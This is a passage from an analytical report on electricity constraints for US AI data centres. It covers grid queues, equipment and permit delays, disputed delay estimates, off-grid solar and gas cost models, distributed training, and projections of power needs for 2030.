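The length of these waits doesn't show how much power utilities connect each year. Virginia has some of the longest waits in the country, yet forecasts reported by S&P Global (2026) put its data-centre demand at 16.6 GW in 2026, up 27.7 per cent (about 3.6 GW) in a year. Texas should add about as much. The sites opening now joined the queue years ago, so a company that applied early can keep growing while a newcomer waits for power.

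Queues also contain many projects that nobody will build. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large customers, nearly five times the state's record peak demand of about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of data-centre demand in Texas as "phantom". They say speculative requests slowed after Senate Bill 6, the state's 2025 law on large customers, required applicants to show that they controlled a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study.

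Real projects still have to wait behind speculative ones while the utility studies them all. A utility may also be able to supply a site for most of the year but not all of it. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* (2026) gives a federal advisory board's example of a utility that could serve a data centre for about 350 days a year. If the utility allowed it, a company could connect without waiting for new lines by using generators for the other 15 days.

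The wait for transformers depends on a few specialised parts. One, a bushing for the device that adjusts a transformer's voltage, takes three to five years to arrive, and the transformer can't leave the factory without it. Expanding factory capacity also takes years. Hitachi Energy announced a new plant in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. Some American companies now buy from Chinese manufacturers instead.

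Gas turbines are scarce because so many developers want them. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 American developers were planning 378 GW of gas plants, half of it on site at data centres. The country built about 220 GW in its last big gas boom, from 2001 to 2005. At that pace the present plans would take more than eight years, though many of them will never be built. Buyers now commonly pay 10 to 15 per cent in advance to hold a place in the queue for on-site equipment. Others take over another firm's orders, as Anthropic did for more than 1.7 GW of gas generators in a $3.4 billion deal, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*.

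Getting permits can take as long as getting equipment, as Oracle found at its campus for OpenAI in New Mexico. The developers planned two gas plants, each emitting just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators found that the two could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They ordered a public hearing and received about 7,155 comments. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and proposed fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and should emit about 37 tons.

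But the fuel cells needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let it cross public land, and federal regulators began a full review in May. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI projects completion in 2028, and Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect any power before 2029.

Local opposition can also delay projects, and it is growing. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. Legislators in at least 12 states had proposed moratoriums by April. Knuhtsen and colleagues think these have had almost no effect on construction in 2026, because they mostly cover places where nobody was about to build. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide for sites above 100 megawatts in the first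 half of the year.

Utilities in a few places have stopped connecting data centres. Kennedy writes that AEP Ohio has paused all new connections because its grid can't absorb the load. He gives no date, but the utility's best-known pause ran from 2023 to 2025, ending once regulators required data centres to pay for most of the capacity they reserved, whether or not they used it. Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting most new data centres around Dublin for several years, but regulators have since allowed them back if they bring their own generation or storage.

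### The report that half of 2026's capacity was in trouble

*Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), published by Sightline Climate in February, counted at least 16 GW of data-centre capacity due to open worldwide in 2026, at about 140 large sites. About 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although sites typically take 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26 per cent of expected capacity was delayed. Wang concluded that it wouldn't be surprising if 30 to 50 per cent of the 2026 capacity were delayed. Many news outlets used this worldwide estimate to report that about half of the capacity planned in the United States for 2026 would be late or cancelled.

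The claim changed as it spread. On 1 April, Bloomberg cited Sightline's figures for the United States, about 12 GW planned and 5 GW under construction, in an article on the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. TechSpot (2026) then applied the 30 to 50 per cent figure to the United States and wrote that the sites would be "delayed or canceled". By the end of June, Kennedy was stating as fact that nearly half of the 12 GW was in trouble because of power hardware. But Sightline had counted only nine cancellations, which Latitude Media took as a sign that delays were the norm.

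Knuhtsen and colleagues think the original estimate was poor too. They say that Sightline tracks mostly large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to slip. One developer, for example, announced a 5 GW campus that would open its first 300 megawatts in 2026, and satellite images show no construction at all. They also say that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. S&P Global's figures support the suspicion that Sightline misses a good deal. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW opening worldwide in 2025, while Virginia and Texas together should add over 7 GW of demand in 2026. (The two counts measure different things, so this is only a rough check.)

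SemiAnalysis sells a rival forecast, and the article is partly an advertisement for it. The article's best evidence is that the company's forecast of American capacity for the end of 2026 changed in six months by about 1 per cent for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 per cent for sites they rent. This shows that construction was going roughly as SemiAnalysis expected, but power may still have been scarce, because the forecast already allowed for slow connections.

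Sightline's estimate doesn't show whether power was the cause. Wang inferred it from missing construction and past delays, not from the causes at each site, and she named equipment shortages and local opposition as well as power. The delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe have mixed causes. In New Jersey, a developer promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 but had about 25 running in mid-December, because suppliers delivered late and installing the cooling took longer than putting up the building. At Denton, Texas, the causes included permits, bad weather, a redesign of Nvidia's chips and possibly an exploding transformer. Only the New Mexico campus is late mainly because of its power supply.

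Even if Sightline was right about the delays, 2026 would be a record year. If half of the 16 GW were delayed, 8 GW would still open, a third more than in 2025. If 30 per cent were delayed, 11 GW would open. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that 2026 was on track to exceed the previous year, but headlines about the delays mostly left this out.

### Whether power or chips are scarcer

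A data centre needs both chips and electricity, so a shortage of one should leave some of the other unused. Companies are short of power if they have chips in storage that they can't plug in, and short of chips if they have finished halls with power but no chips to put in them.

CSIS says that the largest cloud companies already fail the first part of this test, because they can't get enough electricity for the chips they own. It concludes that even access to advanced chips is a secondary concern. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also said he had chips he couldn't plug in, but he said this was because he lacked buildings ready for them. Such a building needs a roof, cooling and wiring as well as a grid connection, so chips may also sit idle because construction is slow.

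Evidence for the opposite shortage, of chips rather than power, has grown since then. Memory was scarce in 2026, and the IEA lists it and advanced packaging among the bottlenecks. Outsiders can't easily check for empty data halls, though. Epoch AI estimates many sites' capacity from satellite images of roofs and cooling equipment, which don't show whether the racks inside are full. Companies also try to order chips and power for the same date, so a shortage of either may appear as a smaller order rather than as unused equipment.

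Companies' spending is further evidence of whether chips or power is scarcer. Anthropic's generators cost about $2 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 comes to about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Anthropic probably expects chips to reach its future sites before grid power does, since it would be unlikely to buy generators on this scale unless it expected to have chips to run on them. But it also rented all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May 2026, which gave it both chips and power, so that deal is consistent with a shortage of either.

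Smaller companies may be limited by money rather than power. Equipment makers give priority to buyers who pay in advance, and Wang found that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers. A start-up that can't afford the deposit on a turbine will say it is waiting for power, even though a richer company would already have the turbine.

CSIS argues that power is the main constraint, citing generating capacity as well as idle chips. American capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, to 1,318 GW. But the total had stagnated or even fallen when CSIS counted only the share of each plant's capacity that PJM credits for the riskiest hours. Onshore wind, credited at 34 per cent, and solar, at 13 per cent, had replaced coal plants, credited at 84 per cent. CSIS concludes that the country has effectively no spare capacity, so every new gigawatt of data centres needs a matching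 gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region.

This is a good argument about peak demand, but it is weaker for the rest of the year. The utility mentioned above has power for 350 days, and data centres that leave the grid at peaks don't need the matching gigawatt. Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe how large companies get around slow grids by paying for a utility's new power plants or batteries, buying land that already has a connection, or generating power on site. CSIS took much of its industry data from SemiAnalysis, so the disagreement is mostly about how well companies can adapt.

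In the summer of 2025, Krugman warned that a shortage of power for data centres could lead to an American recession. He argued that the grid did not have enough spare power for all the planned data centres, and that Memphis showed the drawbacks of making them generate their own. He thought companies might stop investing once they realised this. Investment in computing equipment had supplied more than half of American economic growth in the first half of that year.

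Krugman's warning hasn't come true so far. Since June 2025 the record for the largest site has tripled, and Kennedy reports that spending on American data-centre construction up to April 2026 was running at nearly four times the pace of a year earlier. Krugman was right that on-site gas would cause pollution and legal trouble, but xAI accepted both and kept building. His warning could still come true if courts or voters blocked on-site gas while grid power remained slow to arrive.

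### Why abundant power hasn't put China ahead

China adds generating capacity far faster than the United States. In 2024 American developers installed a record 30 GW of solar and 5 GW of wind, according to CSIS. China's National Energy Administration reported that China added about 277 GW of solar and 80 GW of wind in the same year. China's combined additions were ten times the American total and twice the net growth of all American generating capacity since 2010.

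China's lead is smaller in delivered energy because its solar and wind farms run at a lower share of full output. The shares below are typical for each country.

| | Added in 2024 (GW) | Typical share of full output | Energy per year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, solar | 277 | 14% | 340 |
| China, wind | 80 | 24% | 168 |
| United States, solar | 30 | 24% | 63 |
| United States, wind | 5 | 34% | 15 |

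China added about 508 TWh a year, six and a half times the 78 TWh added by the United States. China also kept opening coal plants, which can run at night.

China doesn't have the largest AI sites in Epoch AI's records, which suggests that power isn't the main limit on AI everywhere. The Chinese site in its comparison of computing capacity, Alibaba's Zhangbei, had the equivalent of about 130,000 Nvidia H100 chips in January 2026, just over a quarter of New Carlisle's capacity at the time. Epoch AI's coverage outside the United States is incomplete, so it may have missed larger sites in China or capacity spread over many small ones.

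The most likely explanation is a shortage of chips. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese factories can't yet make enough good ones to replace them. Plentiful electricity helps a little, because a company with cheap power can afford to run less efficient chips, but it needs more of those chips to do the same work. If China could buy or make as many advanced chips as it wanted, its power supply would become a large advantage, because it could connect new sites while American companies were still waiting for transformers.

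## Cost models of ways around the grid

A company that doesn't want to wait for the grid can generate its own electricity, agree to stop drawing from the grid when power is short, or spread its computers over several smaller sites. The largest AI companies can afford these options. Whether they will pay for them depends on what share of their total costs is electricity and how much a year's delay would cost them.

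### Electricity's share of the cost of compute

If electricity makes up a share s of the cost of compute and its price is multiplied by k, the total cost rises by a fraction s × (k − 1). For example, if electricity is a tenth of the total, doubling its price raises the total by a tenth. A company would rarely give up a data centre over an increase of that size.

Electricity's share of the cost of a data centre depends on which other costs are counted. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) puts the cost of 10 GW of data centres at about $150 billion for the servers and $90 billion for construction. Spreading the server cost over five years and the construction cost over 15 gives $36 billion a year. Running the sites at full power all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost another $7 billion, or about 16 per cent of the total. Including interest and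 wages would reduce that share.

Rental prices imply a much smaller share for electricity. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of $2.40 an hour to rent one H100, an Nvidia GPU. A server with eight H100s draws 7.3 kilowatts on average during training, so each GPU uses about 1 kilowatt once cooling is included. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity is about 3 per cent of the rent, which also has to cover the owner's profit.

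Grid electricity is cheap compared with chips, but off-grid electricity can cost several times as much as grid electricity. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that solar panels and batteries in West Texas would supply a data centre at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour. Paying that instead of 8 cents would add 8 per cent to the rental price of an H100, and nearly 40 per cent to the annual cost in Epoch AI's example.

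### Four ways to power the same data centre

Newkirk and colleagues compare four power systems at 4,317 points spread evenly over the continental United States:

- an ordinary grid connection
- an on-site gas plant with diesel backup
- solar panels and batteries that distribute alternating current (AC), as the grid does
- solar panels and batteries that distribute direct current (DC)

The last three have no grid connection. In the main comparison, every system powers 100,000 GPUs that train AI models continuously, plus cooling that varies with the local weather. The site draws about 100 megawatts on average, but the equipment must be able to supply about 131 megawatts, which covers the highest expected demand and a 5 per cent margin. An off-grid system must meet the full demand in at least 99 per cent of hours.

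Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current. An all-DC site therefore needs no inverters to turn direct current into alternating current, and loses less energy in conversion. This makes it 18 per cent cheaper on average than the AC version. In West Texas the cost falls from 33 cents to 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, which saves $570 million over the life of the site.

The cost of off-grid solar depends more on the worst run of cloudy days than on average sunshine. Newkirk and colleagues found that a site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, yet solar power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour in Colorado and 61 cents in California. Even sunny sites need far more equipment than their average demand suggests. One design for a southern California site that needs at most 65 megawatts has 447 megawatts of panels and enough batteries to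 run the site for 16 hours. Much of such a system's midday output is wasted.

Gas has the opposite cost pattern. Very small plants produce electricity at 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the cost falls steeply with size because large turbines are cheaper per megawatt and burn less fuel per unit of output. In eastern Colorado, gas becomes cheaper than DC solar at about 30 megawatts. The grid is generally the cheapest option if delay is ignored.

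### The speed-adjusted cost

To compare systems that take different lengths of time to build, Newkirk and colleagues add the value of the compute that a company forgoes while it waits:

speed-adjusted cost = (cost of the power system + value of compute forgone) ÷ energy delivered.

They discount all three quantities at 7 per cent a year, so a dollar or a kilowatt-hour counts for less the later it comes. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for a year wastes $2.1 billion of compute.

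The model assumes that a solar site takes two years. A gas plant takes about four, because its turbine arrives after three years and almost a third of the construction has to wait for it. A grid connection takes between two and a half and five years, depending on the region. The model bases these connection times on how long new power plants waited to connect, since comparable records for large customers don't exist.

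| Assumption about gas | DC solar cheapest | Gas cheapest | Grid cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready in four years | 85% of locations | almost none | 15% |
| Ready in three years | 56% | 35% | 9% |

The percentages are shares of land area, not of planned data centres, so a patch of Nevada desert counts as much as one of the same size in northern Virginia. They show that solar could be cheaper in many places, but not that it would be cheaper in most places where companies want to build.

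The same method can put a price on reliability. Raising the share of hours with full power from 90 to 99 per cent is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in extra compute. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent is worth only a tenth as much, and the extra compute doesn't justify the cost at any of the places tested. This is further evidence against the continuity claim, at least for training, because a company that cares only about how much it computes wouldn't pay for a nearly perfect supply.

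### The speed adjustment worked out for West Texas

In Texas the model puts grid power at 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and the wait for a connection at three years. Solar therefore costs 21.5 cents more but arrives a year sooner. The site uses about 0.88 TWh a year. Over the 27 years of the comparison, after discounting:

- solar energy costs $2.5 billion
- grid energy costs $0.5 billion
- the extra year of compute is worth $1.8 billion

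So a company would pay $2.0 billion more for energy to gain $1.8 billion of compute, and the grid comes out slightly ahead. (The same arithmetic gives a saving of about $570 million from direct current, which matches the published figure.)

The published formula instead makes solar cheaper, at about 70 cents per kilowatt-hour against 73 for the grid. It adds the cost of the year of idle GPUs to the grid option, then divides the total by less energy because a site that opens later uses less, so it counts part of the delay twice. Newkirk and colleagues say the ranking would be the same if they counted forgone compute from the day the fastest site opens, but in West Texas that change lowers solar to about 27 cents and the grid to about 26.

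Small changes in the assumptions have large effects. The table gives discounted values in billions of dollars, rounded.

| West Texas case | Compute gained with solar | Extra cost of solar energy | Net gain from solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in 3 years, compute at $2.40 per GPU-hour | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Grid in 4 years | 3.4 | 2.1 | +1.4 |
| Grid in 5 years | 5.0 | 2.1 | +2.9 |
| Grid in 3 years, compute at $1.00 | 0.7 | 2.0 | −1.3 |
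| Grid in 3 years, compute at $4.00 | 3.0 | 2.0 | +0.9 |
| Grid in 3 years, solar a year late | 0 | 1.8 | −1.8 |

Where the grid takes five years, solar is clearly the better choice under either method. Elsewhere, the better choice depends heavily on what an hour of compute is worth. Newkirk and colleagues treat $2.40 as a minimum, because an owner who can't earn that much from a GPU could rent it to somebody else. This is reasonable for GPUs that a company has already bought and can't plug in. But a company that knows its power will be late can order its GPUs later, and then it loses only the profit on a year of computing, not the whole rent. If the profit were $1.00 an hour, waiting for the grid would be better by $1.3 billion. A company afraid of falling behind a rival might value an hour at far more than $2.40.

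The head start also has no value if the chips or the building are late. Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge this for chips and advise companies to use their own delivery dates.

### Gas, nuclear power and earlier solar models

In the model, gas has almost no chance of beating solar if it takes four years to come online. In West Texas, the two extra years without compute would cost $3.4 billion, more than the whole cost of solar energy, so gas would lose even if the plant and its fuel were free. If gas took three years, it would beat solar there as long as gas power cost less than about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

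Four years is far longer than xAI needed at Memphis, where it brought in mobile turbines within months. The model prices only new, permanent gas plants. Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge that companies can rent turbines for now, but expect the supply of rental turbines to run out as construction continues. A company can start on rented turbines and connect to the grid later, and that combination may beat all four systems. The 85 per cent result is therefore a better guide to a future in which rental turbines are scarce than to the choices xAI had.

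Gas may be able to power larger sites than analysts expected. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power, and thought that going further would take major infrastructure such as a large pipeline. Five months later Mississippi approved xAI's 1.2 GW plant. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* estimates that gas power for the AI boom would require the United States to raise its gas production by 10 to 20 per cent, with about as much again for new export terminals. It considers this technically possible and sees institutions and regulation as the main obstacles. (The centre's director, Mark Mills, co-wrote the failed 1999 forecast about computers and electricity.)

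The case for off-grid solar began with an earlier model by Baranko and co-authors. According to Newkirk and colleagues, that study found that solar microgrids (small grids that can run on their own) could power AI data centres in large parts of the United States, and estimated that permits and construction would take two years. Newkirk and colleagues' newer model adds detailed losses, local cooling and a fuller treatment of gas. It takes its two-year timeline from the earlier model, so their agreement on speed isn't independent evidence. Newkirk and colleagues did check the timeline with a solar designer, who gave an average of 18 months and a range of 16 to 24.

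Texas shows that solar can grow quickly once developers have permission to build. Peak solar output on its main grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. But these farms sell to the grid, so they don't have to keep one customer running through a cloudy week.

Nuclear power will come too late for the sites that companies are now planning. Baranko and co-authors thought small modular reactors, which factories would build in sections, were unlikely to be ready in time for near-term demand. The National Center for Energy Analytics also expects nuclear power to contribute mainly after 2030. The last two large reactors completed in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about ten years to build, starting in 2013. If the company had to wait ten years for a reactor to power the 100,000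 GPUs in West Texas, instead of two years for solar, it would forgo $11 billion of compute after discounting.

Restarting a closed reactor is much faster than building a new one. Constellation, an American power company, said in 2025 that it aimed to restart one at Three Mile Island in 2027 to supply Microsoft. But very few such reactors are left. New reactors make more sense for a later expansion, or to replace gas at a site that is already running.

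### Leaving the grid at peak times

A data centre can use the capacity that a grid keeps for its busiest hours if it cuts its use when other customers need that capacity. Suppose a grid can supply 100 GW, and existing demand exceeds 95 GW in 40 hours of the year. A new 5 GW data centre can run at full power in the other 8,720 hours without any new power plants. In the 40 busy hours it has to cut its use, by half on average if existing demand in those hours is spread evenly between 95 and 100 GW. This loses the equivalent of 20 hours at full power, or 0.23 per cent of its annual energy.

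In 2025, Duke University researchers led by Tyler Norris made this kind of calculation for grids across the United States and arrived at the 76 GW estimate mentioned in the first section. Epoch AI describes the requirement as 22 hours of reduced power a year, but partial cuts would be spread over more hours, as in the example.

The exchange strongly favours an AI company, because a site that connected one year earlier would gain as much computing time as it would lose to these cuts in 400 years. The difficulty is mostly on the utility's side. A national total doesn't show whether the lines near a particular site can carry another few hundred megawatts, and grid operators need to be sure that the data centre will cut its demand. Some utilities want a firmer guarantee. The University of Houston's *Growing the US electricity system* reports that they increasingly require the largest computing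 companies to bring their own power, or a strong supply contract, before they can connect.

Engineers have tested whether AI computing can be this flexible, but only on a small scale. Newkirk and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, in which software cut the power of a 256-GPU cluster by a quarter for three hours by slowing or delaying less urgent jobs. The trial doesn't show that a company would slow a training run on 100,000 GPUs. In a larger test, some Texan data centres voluntarily cut their power use during the January 2026 storm.

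### One training run at 23 sites

Utilities can often supply a few hundred megawatts at a site where they can't supply several gigawatts. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said in 2024 that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites predictions that the largest training runs will need 5 GW by 2030 and reports that companies are quietly starting to spread their computing over several data centres.

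Epoch AI worked out what it would take to spread a 10 GW training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would stand beside an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would join them in a ring. Every site would keep a complete copy of the model and repeat the same steps:

1. Take a share of the next batch of training data, in proportion to the site's computing capacity.
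2. Calculate how that data should change the model's parameters.
3. Exchange these changes around the ring until every site has the combined result.
4. Update its copy of the model and start the next batch.

The exchange must be quick enough not to leave the GPUs idle. Epoch AI considers a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters, trained for 100 days in about 1.8 million batches, which allows 4.8 seconds per batch. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres through fibre. At 16 bits per parameter, the changes come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), which a link carrying 6 petabits a second would send in 0.19 seconds. Each exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds, less than 5 per cent of the batch time. This would lengthen the run by at most five days, and by less if the sites could exchange results while they calculated.

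Such a link would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, which together is less than half a per cent of the cost of constructing the data centres.

The slowdown is small only if the batches are very large. Epoch AI assumes 1.1 billion tokens (pieces of text) per batch, a figure it extrapolates from research on smaller models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used at most 63 million per batch to train its V3 model. A batch of that size would take under 0.3 seconds to process, and exchanging the results could add nearly 80 per cent to the training time. A faster network would help, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time would still add about 9 per cent.

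Companies have already used the method over shorter distances or with smaller models. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Both had much better connections than the public internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* gives a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, which is 100 million times slower than the link in the 23-site plan. It concludes that volunteers and small firms training over the internet are unlikely to match the leading companies' compute this decade.

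Splitting a training run across sites makes it harder to stop drawing grid power at peak times. If all 23 sites had to stop whenever one of them did, and each stopped for 22 hours a year at a different time, the run would lose 506 hours, or nearly 6 per cent of the year. To avoid this, engineers would need software that lets the remaining sites continue with smaller batches. More sites and links also mean more equipment that can fail and more permits to obtain in different states.

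The spare capacity is less certain than the network. Epoch AI's largest site, beside a Maryland gas plant, has 800 MW to spare because the plant produces only 2 per cent of what it could in a year. But the plant runs at times of peak demand, when PJM most needs it, and PJM already expects to have too little capacity. A data centre could use such a plant for most of the year if it stopped drawing power from the grid at peaks and if the plant's air permit allowed the plant to run that much. Epoch AI doesn't expect the owners of these plants to offer so much capacity. The plan shows that companies could probably find 10 GW spread across separate sites, but it doesn't show that any of this capacity is for sale.

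### Epoch AI's argument that the power problem is smaller than it looks

In December 2025 Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI published the essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, they argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. This was a change of emphasis for Epoch AI, which had earlier concluded in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* that power was likely to be the first constraint to bind, ahead of chip manufacturing capacity. Both views can be right, because the tightest constraint may still allow fast growth.

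Other work by Epoch AI gives the main reasons for the optimistic view. Companies can pay far more for electricity because chips cost so much. Most grids have spare capacity outside a few peak hours, and a training run can be split among places with spare capacity. The October 2025 report concludes that securing power remains a major challenge but is unlikely to slow AI's growth significantly.

CSIS and Epoch AI both accept that the grid is slow to supply power. They differ mainly over whether avoiding it adds expense or delay. The cost models support Epoch AI's view that it adds expense, as long as the equipment is available. One company can outbid others for a turbine, a battery or a site with a spare connection, but if every AI company tries this, prices rise and some companies still have to wait.

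### Supply, land and permits

Anthropic expects the American AI industry to need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028. Supplying all of that with off-grid solar, in the same proportions as the southern California design, would take about 340 GW of panels. The United States installed about 50 GW of panels in 2024, a record that includes rooftop panels. At that pace, installing 340 GW would take about seven years. Off-grid solar could therefore power some large sites by 2028, but not most of the industry.

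Batteries have a similar problem. A storage expert told Newkirk and colleagues that a large order of the main battery material takes about 12 months to arrive from existing suppliers, most of which are in China. If export restrictions forced buyers to start production elsewhere, the expert thought that would take another 18 to 36 months. A delay that long would cancel out much or all of the time solar saves compared with waiting for the grid.

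The all-DC design needs some equipment that isn't on sale yet, including devices that isolate faults, and most electricians have trained on alternating current (AC). A company could build the AC version instead, which also takes two years in the model. In West Texas, the AC version would cost $570 million more.

The model assumes that land is cheap and that companies can obtain it without delay. At the same proportions, a 1 GW site would need about 28,500 acres of panels, roughly twice the area of Manhattan. A developer may find that much land in the West Texas desert, but not near most cities, and buying or leasing it from many owners could take longer than building the solar farm. Large solar farms also need zoning approval and can meet local opposition.

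Gas needs much less land but pollutes the air, and a court order in the lawsuit over xAI's turbines could cancel out the time they saved. Regulators also limit how long backup diesel generators may run, typically to 200–500 hours a year. That is enough for a data centre that leaves the grid only when demand peaks, but not for one that runs on diesel while it waits for a connection.

A data centre's neighbours may pay some of the cost of the grid option too. Newkirk and colleagues leave out the cost of the new lines and substations that a large data centre can require, which utilities usually recover from all their customers. They cite a report by the Virginia legislature that puts the possible increase in a typical household's bill at $37 a month. If regulators made data centres pay instead, grid power would cost them more and off-grid systems would be more competitive.

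The cost models also assume that every project opens on schedule, but Sightline Climate found that about a quarter of the data-centre capacity expected in 2025 was late. If every option took 50 per cent longer, solar would take three years instead of two and a grid connection would take seven and a half years instead of five, so solar's lead would grow. The lead would shrink if off-grid projects were delayed longer than grid connections. This could well happen with all-DC sites of 100 megawatts, because companies have so far built only pilot versions.

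## Projections of computing power and AI timelines

How much a wait for power would delay AI progress depends on how fast compute is growing, how much of that growth comes from extra electricity, and how well research could continue without it.

### How much of compute growth comes from power

A data centre's compute is its power multiplied by the calculations its chips perform per watt, so

growth in compute = growth in power × growth in compute per watt.

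Epoch AI reports that the compute of the largest AI data centre doubles every seven months and its power every ten, which is growth of 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year. Compute per watt therefore grows 1.4-fold a year, which agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate that AI hardware becomes about 40 per cent more efficient each year.

For a training run, duration is another factor, because a company can get more calculation out of the same chips by running them for longer. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (a non-profit that does research for the electricity industry), divides the growth of the largest training runs into these factors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI as a whole went from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. Its compute rose from the equivalent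 of about 100,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million.

| Growth per year | Compute | Power | Compute per watt | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest data centre | 3.3× | 2.3× | 1.4× | — |
| All of OpenAI's data centres | 4.1× | 3.1× | 1.3× | — |
| Largest training runs | 4× | 2.3× | 1.4× | 1.26× |

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributes. By this measure, power accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth at the largest site, nearly 80 per cent at OpenAI and 60 per cent for training runs.

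If the supply of power stopped growing, compute could still grow by about 1.4-fold a year as chips became more efficient. Those gains come only with new chips, so owners would have to keep replacing old ones. The rate of improvement is also uncertain. EPRI cites 40 per cent a year for nine of the most widely used AI chips and 26 per cent for a broader set of 47. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, could also double efficiency, but a company can make that switch only once.

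EPRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute a language model needs for a given level of performance by two-thirds each year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a similar rate, with algorithms doubling the value of compute every eight months. Compute multiplied by this gain, which researchers call "effective compute", grows about tenfold a year at the largest site (3.3 × 3). With no new power, it would grow a little over fourfold a year if algorithms kept improving just as fast. Algorithms might improve more slowly, because companies find better ones partly by running experiments, which also need compute.

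### Projections of power in 2030

Epoch AI made the best-known early projection in 2024. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* started from Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which took 27 megawatts to train. If training compute kept growing on trend, the largest run of 2030 would use 5,000 times as much, or about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, which together would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The largest run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3, or about 6 gigawatts.

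The study then examined whether anyone could obtain 6 GW. It projected that American data centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that uses other than AI would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If one company had a third of this and used 80 per cent of its share for a single training run, it would have 8 GW spread over many sites, though the estimates ranged from 2 to 45 GW. So 6 GW looked feasible but not certain.

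In August 2025 EPRI used a similar method but made different assumptions about how long training runs would last. Many leading models already took close to 100 days to train, and runs had been getting longer by 26 per cent a year or more. That can't continue, because a run that lasts more than about 15 months will do worse than one that starts later, with better chips and algorithms, and finishes at the same time. EPRI therefore assumed that each year runs would lengthen by only 10 to 20 per cent, efficiency would improve by 33 to 52 per cent, and compute would keep growing about 4.2-fold. Sampling at random from these ranges, it found that power would grow 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year. Starting from about 100 megawatts in early 2025, the largest run would need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. EPRI acknowledges that companies unable to lengthen their runs further might accept slower growth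 in compute instead of building larger sites, in which case its upper figures are too high.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 1–5 GW. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raised the projection to 4–16 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) based its projection on supercomputers rather than models, extrapolating the yearly doubling of the largest system's power demand.

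| Projection | Published | Subject | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* | 2024 | largest training run | 6 GW |
| *International AI Safety Report* | January 2025 | largest training run | 1–5 GW |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | April 2025 | largest AI supercomputer | 9 GW |
| EPRI | August 2025 | largest training run | 4–16 GW |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | February 2026 | largest training run | 4–16 GW |

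These five estimates are not all independent. Epoch AI made the first and helped to write EPRI's, and the 2026 safety report gives the same range as EPRI's. The estimates also mostly project companies' demand for power. Epoch AI says that its work with EPRI did not model in detail the obstacles to supplying that power, and that growth on this scale may not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end of the range.

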